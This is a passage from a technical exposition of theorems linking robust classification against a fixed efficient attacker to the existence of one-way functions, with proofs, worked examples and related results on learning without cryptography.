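If both conditions hold, one-way functions exist. These conditions are weaker than the definitions of robustness and hardness, because they use 0.9 instead of 0.99 and 0.6 instead of a success rate only negligibly above 1/2. The theorem therefore covers every task that meets the definitions and some that do not.

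The published proof is very short because it relies on a known theorem about far-but-indistinguishable pairs. It is easiest to follow for a single task. Extending it to a whole family takes some further steps, which Degwekar and colleagues leave to the reader.

### The two attacked distributions

Let X0 be the distribution of P(x) when x comes from D0, and let X1 be the same for D1. In the repaired Blum-Blum-Shub task, P overwrites the first bit with a 0, so a sample from X0 is a 0 followed by an encoded generator output, and a sample from X1 is a 0 followed by encoded random bits.

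The distributions X0 and X1 are statistically far apart because R can separate them. P(x) always lies in the ball around x, so R labels P(x) correctly whenever R is right on the whole ball. R therefore outputs 1 on at least 90 per cent of strings from X1 and on at most 10 per cent of strings from X0. Statistical distance is the largest gap any test can achieve between these two rates, so it is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

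An efficient test does much worse. Suppose that a test T outputs 1 with probability q0 on strings from X0 and with probability q1 on strings from X1. As a classifier for attacked inputs, T is right with probability

1/2 × (1 − q0) + 1/2 × q1 = 1/2 + (q1 − q0)/2

By the hardness assumption this is at most 0.6, so q1 − q0 is at most 0.2. The same bound applies to q0 − q1, since T could reverse its answers. T may also use labelled samples from the task, because a learner may use them.

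### Running the sampler backwards

Suppose now that X0 and X1 are samplable. An efficient algorithm then produces a string X_b(r) from a class bit b and random bits r, which gives the candidate for a one-way function:

f(b, r) = X_b(r)

Computing f is easy. Inverting it on an attacked input produces random bits and a class bit, which is a guess at the input's class. If the guess is right often enough, the inverter classifies better than the hardness assumption allows.

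An ordinary inverter does not guarantee a good guess of the class bit b. Suppose r is a random number from 1 to 10. In class 0, f outputs "heads" unless r = 10, and in class 1 it outputs "heads" only if r = 10. The two classes are at statistical distance 0.8, and 90 per cent of heads come from class 0. Given "heads", an inverter may still return b = 1 and r = 10 every time, which is a valid inverse but has the wrong class bit nine times out of ten.

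The guess becomes useful if the inverter returns a random inverse, chosen with equal probability from all the inputs that f maps to the given output. This is harder in general than finding an arbitrary inverse. But Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that if one-way functions do not exist, then for every efficiently computable f and every constant c, an efficient algorithm returns inverses whose joint distribution with the output is within 1/nᶜ of the ideal one.

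The algorithm uses hashing to find a random inverse of y. It chooses a random hash function h and a random string v, then searches for an input that f maps to y and h maps to v. An ordinary inverter can do this search because the function that maps x to both f(x) and h(x) is also efficient to compute. If v is slightly longer than necessary to distinguish the inverses of y, most choices of v match none of them and very few match more than one. When the search succeeds, the random choice of v has therefore in effect determined the inverse. The number of inverses is unknown, so the algorithm starts with a long v and shortens it until the search succeeds.

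### Where the figure of 0.82 comes from

For an output y, let p be the probability that the class bit was 1, given y. A random inverse of y contains the bit 1 with the same probability p. The true bit b and the recovered bit b′ therefore agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + θ²)/2, where θ = 2p − 1

The number θ measures how strongly y indicates one class. It is 0 if both classes are equally likely given y, and 1 or −1 if y determines the class.

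The average of |θ| over all outputs y equals the statistical distance α between X0 and X1. This follows from the accuracy of the best guess at b, which is the likelier class given y. For a given y, the guess is right with probability (1 + |θ|)/2. Averaged over y, this probability is (1 + α)/2, because α is the largest gap that any test can achieve.

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the average of θ² is at least α². With α = 0.8 this gives

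Pr[ b′ = b ] ≥ 1/2 + α²/2 = 1/2 + 0.64/2 = 0.82

No efficient classifier can exceed 0.6, so no efficient algorithm can find random inverses of f, even approximately. A theorem of Impagliazzo and Luby then implies that one-way functions exist. The function that is one-way in the ordinary sense may be a modified version of f, but it can also be computed efficiently.

The bound of 0.82 cannot be improved for a single inversion, because in the example with heads and tails, |θ| is 0.8 for both outputs and a random inverse gives the right class with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This probability can be higher for other pairs at the same distance. If the attacked input reveals its class 80 per cent of the time and is blank otherwise, the recovered bit is right on every revealing input and on half of the blank ones, which is 90 per cent in all.

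### How large the gap must be

The calculation explains a condition in Degwekar and colleagues' theorem about pairs. They state the theorem for a statistical distance α above 0.8 and an efficient advantage β below 0.4, and add that any constants with α² > β will do. An advantage of β allows a success rate of (1 + β)/2, while one random inversion guarantees (1 + α²)/2, so the two conflict exactly when α² > β. In Theorem 9.1, α² is 0.64, well above the β of 0.2.

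Elsewhere, the same paper requires only α > β. This version is also correct, but it needs more than one inversion. *Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2019) explains why. One random inverse gives the likelier class with probability (1 + |θ|)/2, which may be only slightly more than half. A majority vote over the class bits of many random inverses of the same output almost always gives the likelier class, so the algorithm's success rate approaches (1 + α)/2, the best possible. The vote can still be wrong when the two classes are almost equally likely, but then the choice hardly affects the success rate.

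With heads and tails, voting raises the success rate from 82 to almost 90 per cent. For weaker robust classifiers, the proof can fail without voting. Suppose that R is right on 70 per cent of the attacked inputs in each class and that no efficient learner exceeds 60 per cent. Then α is at least 0.4 and β is 0.2. A single inversion guarantees only 58 per cent, which is consistent with the 60 per cent limit, but voting gets close to 70 per cent and contradicts it. Theorem 9.1 therefore holds for other constants too, as long as R's accuracy on the attacked inputs exceeds that of efficient learners by a fixed margin.

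Naor and Rothblum had already proved the voting version for pairs of distributions in *Learning to Impersonate* (2006). The number of inversions in their proof grows slightly faster than 1/g², where g is the gap between α and β, so even a gap that shrinks like 1/n yields one-way functions.

*A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich, 1990) gave the first proof that far-but-indistinguishable pairs yield cryptography, using a different method. It replaces each sample with a long list of independent samples from the same distribution, which brings the statistical distance close to 1, and then puts a bit in front of the list. In one version, the bit correctly labels the distribution the list came from, so anyone with unlimited time could work it out from the list. In the other, the bit is a fresh coin flip, which adds almost one more bit of randomness. No efficient test can tell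 the two versions apart, so the first looks more random than it is. Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Luby had already shown how to build a pseudorandom generator from such a distribution.

Goldreich's argument works when the efficient advantage is negligible, because the advantage then stays negligible on a list with polynomially many entries. It does not directly cover an advantage of 0.2. The standard argument bounds the advantage on a list by the sum of the advantages on its entries, so with five entries the bound is 1, which is trivial. Random inversion avoids this problem because it works on one attacked input at a time.

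### From one task to a task family

A hard-to-learn family contains many tasks, and the learner receives only samples from its task. A one-way function f must not contain a hidden task, so the natural fix is to use some of f's random input bits to choose the task. The output of f must then be chosen carefully.

f must output more than the attacked input x′, as a toy family of tasks with a hidden bit k shows. When k = 0, attacked inputs from class 0 are always the string 0 and those from class 1 are always the string 1. When k = 1, the strings are swapped. Within each task the classes are at distance 1. But someone who sees only x′ = 0 learns nothing about the class, because k could be either bit, so a random inverse of f gives the right class only half the time. A single labelled sample would reveal k, and therefore the class.

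The function's output should not include the full description of the task, because the inverter would then need that description as input, and a learner does not have it. Including it might also make the function easy to invert. In the repaired Blum-Blum-Shub task, for example, the description contains the secret primes p and q, and anyone who has them can run the generator backwards.

The right choice is to output what a learner sees, namely the labelled samples S and the attacked input:

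f(t, r, b, u) = (S, x′)

Here t stands for the random bits that select the task, r for those that generate the samples in S, and b for the class bit. The bits u supply the randomness for drawing a fresh input x from D_b, running P on x, and generating any samples that P uses.

If an efficient algorithm I finds random inverses of this f, a learner can use it as follows:

1. Draw the labelled samples S from the unknown task.
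2. Output a classifier with S and the program I built in.
3. When the classifier receives an attacked input x′, it runs I on (S, x′) and returns the class bit from the result.

In the hardness experiment, S and x′ have exactly the same joint distribution as the output of f on random bits, so the inverter I receives input from the distribution on which it works. The bits t that it returns may describe a different task from the real one, but this doesn't matter because the learner uses only the class bit.

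Naor and Rothblum had used a similar construction for a different problem. Bob identifies himself to Alice using a shared secret, and an eavesdropper, Eve, tries to learn to impersonate him. They defined a function whose input includes the secret and whose output includes everything Eve has observed. Picking a random input that produces this output gives Eve a secret that fits her observations. They proved that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions do not exist (here, a function counts as one-way if it is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths).

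### Why the samples contain enough information

The calculation of 0.82 needs one more check. For the new f, θ measures how strongly S and x′ together indicate a class, so its average size depends on how well an observer with unlimited time could guess the class from S and x′ alone. The classifier R does not directly show how well this observer could guess, because R depends on the task, which the observer does not know.

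The counting argument of Bubeck and colleagues closes the gap. If the task sampler uses m random bits, there are at most 2ᵐ tasks. The observer can therefore take one robust classifier per task, measure its robust error on each class using S, and keep the classifier with the lowest error on its worse class.

With about 3,500 × m samples from each class (about 3.5 million for m = 1,000), all the measured errors are within one percentage point of the true errors with probability at least 0.99. The right classifier has a true robust error of at most 10 per cent on each class, so its measured error is at most 11 per cent. The chosen candidate's measured error is no higher, so its true error is at most 12 per cent.

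The observer therefore guesses the class correctly with probability at least 0.99 × 0.88, or about 0.87. This puts the average of |θ| at 0.74 or more, and one random inversion recovers the right class with probability at least

1/2 + 0.74²/2 ≈ 0.77

The figure is 0.77 rather than 0.82 because a finite sample determines a good classifier only approximately. More samples would bring the figure as close to 0.82 as desired, but 0.77 already contradicts the limit of 0.6.

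The observer's search serves only to show that S contains the information, and nobody has to carry it out. The learner draws the samples and runs I, and both steps are efficient.

Impagliazzo and Luby's algorithm returns inverses that are only approximately random, but its error can be as small as 1/n, which lowers the success rate by at most 1/n. The algorithm also may not work at every input length. If no function is one-way in the usual sense, f may be easy to invert at infinitely many lengths and still hard at infinitely many others. This is still enough for a contradiction, because every learner fails on a hard task at all sufficiently large lengths. If the task is hard only at infinitely many lengths, it gives a weaker one-way function that is hard to invert only at infinitely many lengths.

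### The premises and their uses

| Premise | Use in the proof |
|---|---|
| Each task has a robust classifier, fast or slow | Keeps the attacked classes statistically far apart |
| P moves inputs by at most ε | Ensures that the robust classifier is right on P's outputs |
| Every efficient learner is right at most 60 per cent of the time on P's outputs | Contradicts the success rate of the inverter |
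| P is efficient | Makes f easy to compute |
| P is universal and does not query the classifier | Fixes f before anyone chooses an inverter |
| Efficient algorithms draw the task and its samples | Makes f easy to compute and limits the number of tasks to 2ᵐ |
| Learners may take polynomially many samples | Lets S determine a good classifier |

The argument is not circular because P is universal. If P queried the classifier, f would depend on the classifier, which contains an algorithm I for inverting f.

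The definition of hardness is also slightly broader than the theorem allows. It lets P be any attacker of polynomial size, which could mean a separate program for each input length, with no common rule for producing them. A one-way function in the usual sense needs a single algorithm that computes it at all lengths, so P has to be a single algorithm too. The simple attackers in the constructed tasks meet this condition; for instance, overwriting the first bit works the same way at every length.

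The samplability premises are just as necessary. Goldreich points out that pairs of distributions that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable exist without any unproved assumption if they need not be efficiently samplable. Such a pair gives no one-way function, because f would not be efficiently computable.

The robust classifier is the only algorithm in the theorem whose speed does not matter. The proof uses it only as a test that proves a statistical distance and as a candidate in the observer's search, and neither use has a time limit. Degwekar and colleagues mention an efficient robust classifier in their informal summary, but Theorem 9.1 requires only that a robust classifier exist. The theorem therefore also covers samplable tasks whose robust classifiers are all too slow to run, if a universal attacker defeats every efficient learner. Bubeck and colleagues'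 first cryptographic task is an example if its generator has no trapdoor.

The argument works only if a robust classifier exists. None exists for the task of telling whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. In that task, a random inverse of f gives the right class exactly half the time, so being able to compute such an inverse does not lead to a contradiction.

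## What can be learned if one-way functions do not exist

The proof in the last section turns an inverter into a learner. That proof uses the learner only to derive a contradiction, but if one-way functions do not exist, the inverter exists and the learner can be run. The learner works for any samplable task family that has robust classifiers, against any single efficient attacker chosen in advance.

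### Sampling an explanation for the data

The learner contains two programs, the attacker P and the one that draws tasks from the family. Given labelled samples S and an attacked input x′, the inverter picks at random one complete account of how they could have been generated. The account includes a task description, the random bits behind each sample, and the class of the input that P turned into x′. The learner outputs that class.

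The inverter returns tasks more often if they make the data more probable. If two tasks are equally likely beforehand and the data are three times as probable under the first, the inverter returns the first task three times out of four. Statisticians call this sampling from the posterior distribution.

In the repaired Blum-Blum-Shub task, an account consists of two primes, plus one seed for each sample from class 0. With enough samples, any primes that fit the data classify new strings almost as well as the true ones. Finding such primes amounts to breaking the generator, which is feasible because no generator is secure if one-way functions do not exist.

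One such draw has at most twice the error of the best possible rule. Suppose that, given S and x′, the best guess at the class is wrong with probability e. The true class and the sampled class are then two independent draws from the same distribution, so they differ with probability

2e(1 − e) ≤ 2e

If E is the average of e over all data and inputs, the learner's average error is at most 2E(1 − E). For E = 0.1 this is 0.18, which matches the success rate of 0.82 in the last section. The "best possible rule" is the one used by the observer with unlimited time from that section. With enough samples, its error is at most slightly above that of the task's robust classifier. So if the robust classifier fails on 1 per cent of inputs, the learner fails on at most about 2 per cent.

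Taking a majority vote over many draws removes the factor of two but requires much more computation. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) calculate the number of votes for a learner that receives the program generating its labelled examples. Their learner takes 8n log(1/δ)/ε⁴ votes to come within ε of the best possible success rate on n-bit inputs, except with probability δ. For n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is more than 20 million runs of the inverter for each input. The factor n appears because the learner fixes the random bits for all votes beforehand, so the same bits must give the right vote on up to 2ⁿ inputs. A learner that draws fresh bits for each input does not need this factor.

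### Learners that know how the data arise

Before robust classification was studied, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested in 1990 that, without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm could continue any sequence that an efficient process had begun. They called this universal extrapolation but left out the details. Cryptographers now often use the name for the inversion step itself. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as "reverse sampling" the random bits behind a given output, which is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

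Chakraborty and colleagues' own use of reverse sampling also doubles the error. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a simulator without access to a proof must be able to imitate it up to some error ε. In the non-interactive version, both parties also share a random reference string. In an older argument, Rafail Ostrovsky and Avi Wigderson take a genuine reference string, reverse-sample random bits that would make the simulator produce it, and check the proof the simulator produces from those bits. For a true statement, this is guaranteed to succeed only with probability 1 − 2ε, because the simulator's error enters once through the string and once through the proof. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example where the success rate is (1 − ε)², so a sharper analysis of the same algorithm could not remove the loss, and they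 use repetition to overcome it.

The first learner for labelled examples came from Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton in 1993. In their setting, an efficient process draws a function f, another efficient process draws inputs, and the learner sees random inputs with their labels. If one-way functions do not exist, the learner predicts f on a fresh input with small error, on average over f. Goldberg and colleagues explain a simple version of the proof for uniformly random inputs:

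1. Build a generator that uses its seed to choose f and the inputs x₁, …, x_m, and outputs the inputs followed by their labels.
2. Without one-way functions there are no pseudorandom generators, so some efficient test tells this output from random bits.
3. Replace the labels by coin flips one at a time. The test's behaviour must change somewhere along the way, and this gives a rule that predicts one label from the inputs and the earlier labels.
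4. To classify a new input, put it in the place of the input whose label the rule predicts.

The resulting advantage is small. For example, a test with advantage 0.1 on 1,000 examples gives a predictor that is right 50.005 per cent of the time. Blum and colleagues instead got accurate predictions by inverting a suitable function.

This theorem does not quite cover attacked inputs, because it requires f and the input distribution to be chosen independently. In the repaired Blum-Blum-Shub task, the same two primes determine both. Also, after an attack, the same string may come from either class, so the string need not determine its label.

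Naor and Rothblum's setting is broader in another way, because the source may change as it runs. Bob's program starts from a secret of s bits and may update its internal state after every message. An eavesdropper, Eve, has to produce Bob's next message with nearly the right distribution. Naor and Rothblum track how uncertain an observer with unlimited time still is about the initial secret. If different plausible secrets lead to noticeably different predictions, the next message is expected to reveal something about the secret. Otherwise, Eve can already predict well. The uncertainty starts at no more than s bits and cannot fall below zero, so Eve predicts badly in only a few rounds.

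After a number of rounds proportional to s/(ε²δ²), Eve can get within statistical distance ε of the right distribution, except with probability δ. If one-way functions do not exist, this also holds for an efficient Eve, provided she knows the programs that generate the secret and the messages.

### A learner that does not know the distribution

Hirahara and Nanashima removed this requirement in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). Their learner also samples explanations for the data, but from all short programs instead of from a known family of tasks.

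The "time-bounded universal distribution" is the distribution of a universal computer's output when it runs random bits as its program for t steps. If a d-bit program generates the real data within t steps, the random bits begin with that program with probability about 2⁻ᵈ (up to a constant factor in the exponent). The universal distribution therefore gives every data sequence at least about 2⁻ᵈ times its true probability.

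This one inequality limits the total prediction error. Measured in bits, a predictor that follows the universal distribution loses at most about d more than one that knows the true source, however long the sequence. If d is 1,000 and there are a million observations, the average excess is 0.001 bits per observation. By a standard inequality, the predictions are then within statistical distance 0.02 of the true ones on average. The number of rounds needed is proportional to s/(ε²δ), which improves on Naor and Rothblum's bound by a factor of 1/δ. (Hirahara and Nanashima give the earlier bound as s/(ε⁴δ²), which would make the improvement larger.)

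Eve can decide when to make her prediction without knowing Bob's program. Hirahara and Nanashima have her pick a round at random, which works because only a small fraction of the rounds can surprise her, no matter when Bob starts using his secret. Naor and Rothblum had mistakenly argued that she must know the program, because Bob might ignore his secret until some late round.

A classifier should output the most likely label, and a learner that predicts the next label by sampling from the correct distribution can be less accurate. In Hirahara and Nanashima's example, the label is 1 with probability 2/3 whatever the input. Always answering 1 is right with probability 2/3, but sampling the answer is right with probability only 5/9. They therefore sample many possible labels and take the majority. A direct analysis shows that about 1/ε⁵ examples suffice for this method, and a more careful one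 reduces the number to s/ε², which is optimal up to a constant factor.

This version applies directly to attacked inputs. The learner runs P on its own labelled samples and trains on the results. The secret is the s-bit task description, and the learner's error is at most ε above that of the best function of the attacked input, even if that function is too slow to compute. The task's robust classifier is also a function of the attacked input, so if it fails on at most 10 per cent of inputs from each class, the learner fails on at most 10 per cent plus ε, averaged over tasks. For s = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the learner needs about 400,000 examples, ignoring the constant factor.

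The learner no longer needs the program that draws tasks, so keeping that program secret gives no protection. Hirahara and Nanashima make the same point about Bloom filters, which are compact data structures for checking whether an item is in a set. Without one-way functions, an attacker can find items that a Bloom filter wrongly accepts. Hiding the filter's source code does not prevent this, a question the earlier proof left open, unless whoever builds the filter uses far more computing time than the attacker.

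They also show that either all of many learning problems can be solved efficiently or none can. Suppose that, for every efficient way of drawing functions, some efficient learner can predict the drawn function slightly better than chance on uniformly random inputs, possibly by asking for the labels of inputs it chooses. Then one-way functions do not exist, so all the stronger learners above exist.

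### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, which differ in how hard NP problems are and how much cryptography is possible. Degwekar and colleagues also call their five cases of robust learning worlds, but these are different from Impagliazzo's. The last column of the table covers samplable tasks that have a robust classifier, where the attacker is efficient and fixed in advance.

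| World | What holds | Efficient learning against the fixed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy, even in the worst case | Possible for every task |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems have hard instances, but hard instances are rare | Possible for every task |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Possible for most tasks in every family |
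| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Impossible for some families |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Impossible for some families |

Pessiland got its name because it seemed to combine the disadvantages of the other worlds. Many problems there are infeasible, but they can't be used to keep a secret because nobody can generate hard instances together with their solutions. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest the name "Learnabilica" instead, since machine learning would work extremely well there. Nobody has ruled out that we live in Pessiland. Goldberg and colleagues report that a 2026 result characterises its learning power exactly, though in a different learning setting.

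In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) constructed a learner that works for every efficient source, whereas the 2023 learner may fail on rare ones. They assume that an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. This assumption holds in Heuristica because NP problems are easy on average there. The learner treats the first part of its data as background information and extrapolates only from the rest. They prove that it thereby avoids the unusual strings on which an average-case algorithm fails.

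Their learner also needs fewer examples. For functions with an s-bit description and inputs from a source with an a-bit description, earlier learners in Heuristica needed about (s + a)³/ε⁸ examples, and the new one needs about (s + a)/ε². With s + a = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the number falls from about 10¹⁷ to 100,000, again ignoring constant factors. The comparison assumes labels are correct or flipped independently at random, and the earlier learners tolerate some kinds of noise that the new one does not.

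### What a practitioner could use

All these learners are efficient only in that they run in polynomial time, and the polynomial can be enormous. The 2025 learner's running time depends on t^(1/δ), where t is the time it takes to generate the data and δ is the share of rounds in which the learner may fail. If t is a million steps and δ is 0.1, t^(1/δ) is 10⁶⁰.

The non-existence of one-way functions also does not show how to write an inverter. Levin found a general method in 1973, which runs all programs in parallel, gives the shorter ones more time, and stops when one returns an input that the function maps to the required output. If some 1,000-bit program is a fast inverter, this search is slower than that program by a factor of up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, which the theory treats as a constant.

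Outside Algorithmica and Heuristica, the guarantee holds only on average over tasks, so a particular task may be an exception. Hirahara and Nanashima describe the exceptions using "computational depth". Roughly, a string is deep if it has a short description but recovering the string from that description takes a very long time. The learner's running time grows exponentially with the depth of the task description. Efficient processes almost never produce deep strings, so the learner is fast on most tasks. But nobody can check whether a given task description is deep, because no algorithm computes the length of a string's shortest description.

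Success on every task would require a stronger assumption than the absence of ordinary one-way functions. The assumption concerns functions with a public parameter. Such a function is hard if every efficient inverter fails for infinitely many parameter values, even if nobody can find those values. Goldberg and colleagues show that the learner given the program that generates its examples succeeds for every such program exactly when no function is hard in this sense.

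Input length causes a similar problem. The absence of ordinary one-way functions guarantees inverters only at infinitely many lengths, which could be very far apart, so a learner for images of a particular size might never work. Getting a learner for all sufficiently large inputs requires the stronger assumption that every efficiently computable function can be inverted at all sufficiently large lengths. Most of the theorems above, including those of Hirahara and Nanashima, make this assumption.

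For security, the most important limitation is that the learner relies on a known attacker, P. It classifies x′ by treating it as an output of P, so it has no basis for classifying x′ if P could not have produced it. Suppose that another attacker in the repaired Blum-Blum-Shub task overwrites the first bit, as P does, and also flips one bit of the encoded part. The true robust classifier corrects the flip, but the encoded part is no longer a codeword. P could not have produced the altered string from either class, so the inverter may return anything. Training against the new attacker as well would fix this failure, but whether one learner can withstand all attackers is a separate problem.

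Little of this would help someone who trains image classifiers today, because training on attacked inputs is already a standard defence and the theorems add no usable algorithm to it. Goldberg and colleagues note that the guarantees cover every function with a small circuit, far more than practical learning methods are known to achieve, and that narrower classes of functions are more likely to have efficient learners. Similarly, a learner for one task family has to invert only the function built from that family and its attacker, which may be easy even if one-way functions exist. For example, when the classes are bell curves with unknown centres, statisticians can often use a simple formula to sample centres that fit the data.

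## Building a hard task from any one-way function

The learners in the last section work by inverting functions, so they can fail if one-way functions exist. Degwekar and colleagues prove in Theorem 7.5 that there is then a task on which every efficient learner fails. They can build this task from any one-way function, so unlike the repaired Blum-Blum-Shub task, it does not depend on factoring being hard.

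### A label rule that no efficient learner can predict

The construction uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which maps an input x to one bit using a secret key k. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) had already shown how to build pseudorandom functions from such generators in *How to Construct Random Functions*.

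Their method uses a generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Let G₀(s) and G₁(s) be the first and second halves of G's output on seed s. The computation of F_k(x) starts with k and reads x one bit at a time, applying G₀ for each 0 and G₁ for each 1. The value of F_k(x) is the first bit of the final string, which for x = 101 is G₁(G₀(G₁(k))). A 100-bit key fixes the function's values on more than 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits, and each value takes only 100 runs of G to compute.

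If an attacker queries F_k at polynomially many inputs, the answers depend on only polynomially many of these runs. We can replace the outputs of those runs with truly random strings, one run at a time, until the attacker is querying a truly random function. Each replacement changes the attacker's behaviour by a negligible amount, because we could use a larger change to distinguish G's output from random bits.

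This already gives a task that is hard to learn. Class 0 consists of pairs (x, F_k(x)) and class 1 of pairs (x, 1 − F_k(x)), with x random in both. Each labelled sample reveals one value of F_k, but classifying a pair with a new x requires predicting F_k(x).

### The task and its three properties

Degwekar and colleagues protect each pair with an error-correcting code and put the label in front:

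D0: (0, Encode(x, F_k(x)))

D1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)))

Here x consists of n − 1 random bits, Encode turns the n-bit pair into m bits, and Decode recovers the pair after any m/8 of those bits are flipped. Such codes exist with m proportional to n. Drawing a task from the family means drawing a key k.

**Ordinary classification is easy.** The first bit is the label, so a classifier that outputs it never makes a mistake on an unaltered input.

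**A fast robust classifier exists.** Given k, it ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to get a pair (x, c), and outputs 0 if c = F_k(x) and 1 otherwise. If the attacker flips at most m/8 bits, decoding returns the original pair. The classifier is therefore correct on the whole ball around every input, which is more than the 99 per cent the definition requires.

A better code raises the tolerance to almost m/4. Degwekar and colleagues also mention, without a proof, that list decoding could raise it to almost m/2, but this cannot work under their own definition of robustness. Codewords of such a code typically differ in about half their positions, so an attacker can take an input from class 0, draw a sample from class 1, and flip half the bits where the two differ. The result is about m/4 flips from both strings, and no classifier can give it both labels.

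**Robust learning is hard.** The attacker P overwrites the first bit with a 0. Suppose that some efficient learner still classifies the attacked inputs correctly with probability 1/2 + a. Anyone who can query an unknown function g, which is either F_k or truly random, could then use the learner to find out which it is:

1. Pick random inputs x and class bits b, query g(x), and give the learner samples built as above, with g in place of F_k.
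2. Wait for the learner to output a classifier.
3. Build one more sample in the same way, overwrite its first bit with a 0, and check whether the classifier recovers b.

If g is F_k, this is the hardness experiment, and the classifier succeeds with probability 1/2 + a. If g is random and the last x is new, g(x) is a fresh random bit, so the encoded pair carries no information about b and the classifier succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. With a million samples and 99-bit inputs, the chance that the last x repeats an earlier one is below one in 10²³. The success probabilities in the two cases therefore differ by almost exactly a, and since F_k is pseudorandom, a must be negligible.

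The same argument applies to a learner that can query F_k at inputs of its choice, because the tester can forward those queries to g. Servedio makes this point about pseudorandom functions in general.

By the counting theorem, a learner with unlimited time needs only a number of samples proportional to the length of the key, so the obstacle is not a shortage of data.

### A version with 16 bits

For example, let x have two bits, and let the key be a table of values: F_k(00) = 1, F_k(01) = 0, F_k(10) = 1 and F_k(11) = 1. The code repeats each bit five times and decodes by majority vote. The attacker may flip two bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of code for its own hard tasks.

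| | Class 0, x = 10 | Class 1, x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair (x, c) | 10, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Sample | 0 11111 00000 11111 | 1 11111 00000 00000 |
| After two flips | 0 11011 00000 11101 | 0 11111 00000 00100 |
| Answer from the first bit | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| Pair after decoding | 10, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Is c equal to F_k(10) = 1? | Yes, so class 0 | No, so class 1 |

A learner without the key can decode too, because the code is public. In the right-hand column it recovers x = 10 and c = 0, but it cannot tell the class unless it has already seen a sample with x = 10. With inputs this short, a few samples reveal the whole table, so the real construction needs long inputs.

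This code fails if three flips fall in the same block. For a 100-bit pair, a repetition code withstands flips in at most 0.5 per cent of the string, however many copies it makes, while the code in Theorem 7.5 withstands flips in 12.5 per cent.

### Earlier tasks that were hard to learn

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which introduced the standard model of learning, also linked ciphers to unlearnable functions. If an encryption scheme stays secure even against an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted, the attacker cannot find an algorithm that computes the encryption function, even approximately. Valiant pointed out that this means the function is not learnable.

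Degwekar and colleagues credit Michael Kearns and Valiant with the task of telling (x, F_k(x)) from (x, 1 − F_k(x)). However, Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) credits Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali with showing that such functions are hard to learn, and builds its own tasks from public-key encryption. In that setting, Alice publishes a program for a function f and keeps a secret that lets her compute its inverse. Eve, an eavesdropper, can choose any x and compute y = f(x), which gives her a correct example (y, x) of the inverse. If she could learn the inverse from such examples, she could read messages sent to Alice.

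This approach needs a stronger assumption than Theorem 7.5 does, but it produces much simpler functions that are hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas, finite automata or shallow circuits of threshold gates (a simple kind of neural network) could break RSA and factor certain large numbers.

Kearns and Valiant kept the functions simple partly by adding information to the input. Decrypting an RSA message y means raising it to a large secret power, which seems to take many steps in sequence. As Servedio explains, they include y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on in the input, so decryption only requires multiplying some of these numbers together. The extra numbers do not help the learner, because it could have computed them from y. The first bit in Theorem 7.5 is also added to the input, but a learner could not have computed it, and it gives away the answer.

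### Hard tasks exist exactly when one-way functions do

The task in Theorem 7.5 meets every premise of Theorem 9.1. An efficient algorithm can draw k and generate samples with it, the robust classifier is always right, and a single simple attacker limits every efficient learner to a success rate of almost exactly 1/2. Together, the two theorems show that samplable task families that have robust classifiers but are hard to learn robustly exist if and only if one-way functions exist. "Hard" here still means that one efficient attacker, fixed in advance, defeats every efficient learner.

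One-way functions are therefore the weakest assumption that can produce such a task.

The two theorems also turn weak hardness into strong hardness. Suppose someone finds a samplable task whose only robust classifier is slow, fails on 10 per cent of inputs and tolerates just one flip, while efficient learners are right 60 per cent of the time. By Theorem 9.1, one-way functions exist. Theorem 7.5 then gives a task with a fast and perfect robust classifier that withstands flips in an eighth of the string, while efficient learners do no better than chance. The new task need not resemble the old one, which is no harder than before.

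Gourdeau and colleagues start from the weaker assumption that some class of functions is hard to learn in Valiant's model. They repeat each input bit several times and append the label. A robust learner for the new task would also learn the original functions. It could train on encoded versions of the original labeled samples. To classify a new input, we would encode it and append an arbitrary bit, since a robust classifier has to be right whatever that bit is.

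This result is consistent with the equivalence, because a learner fails in Valiant's model if it fails on even one function or input distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues note that researchers do not believe this kind of hardness is enough to construct one-way functions.

### Is the example artificial?

Degwekar and colleagues point out two limitations of their task. First, its difficulty comes from the pseudorandom function, not the perturbation. As in any task that uses the BPR trick, the attacker only removes the part that reveals the answer.

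The second limitation is that the samples are "evasive", meaning that a learner who has seen many of them still cannot generate new ones. The learner can easily encode a new x together with a random bit c, and the result always belongs to one of the two classes, but the learner does not know which, so it can only guess the first bit. This prevents the task from serving as a public-key encryption scheme, in which anyone must be able to produce a fresh sample from a chosen class. Not all hard learning problems are evasive, since Eve can generate as many examples of Alice's inverse function as she likes.

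A sceptic could go further and call the whole example contrived. Photographs of cats and dogs have no pixel that encodes the correct label, so we may learn little about photographs from a task that has one.

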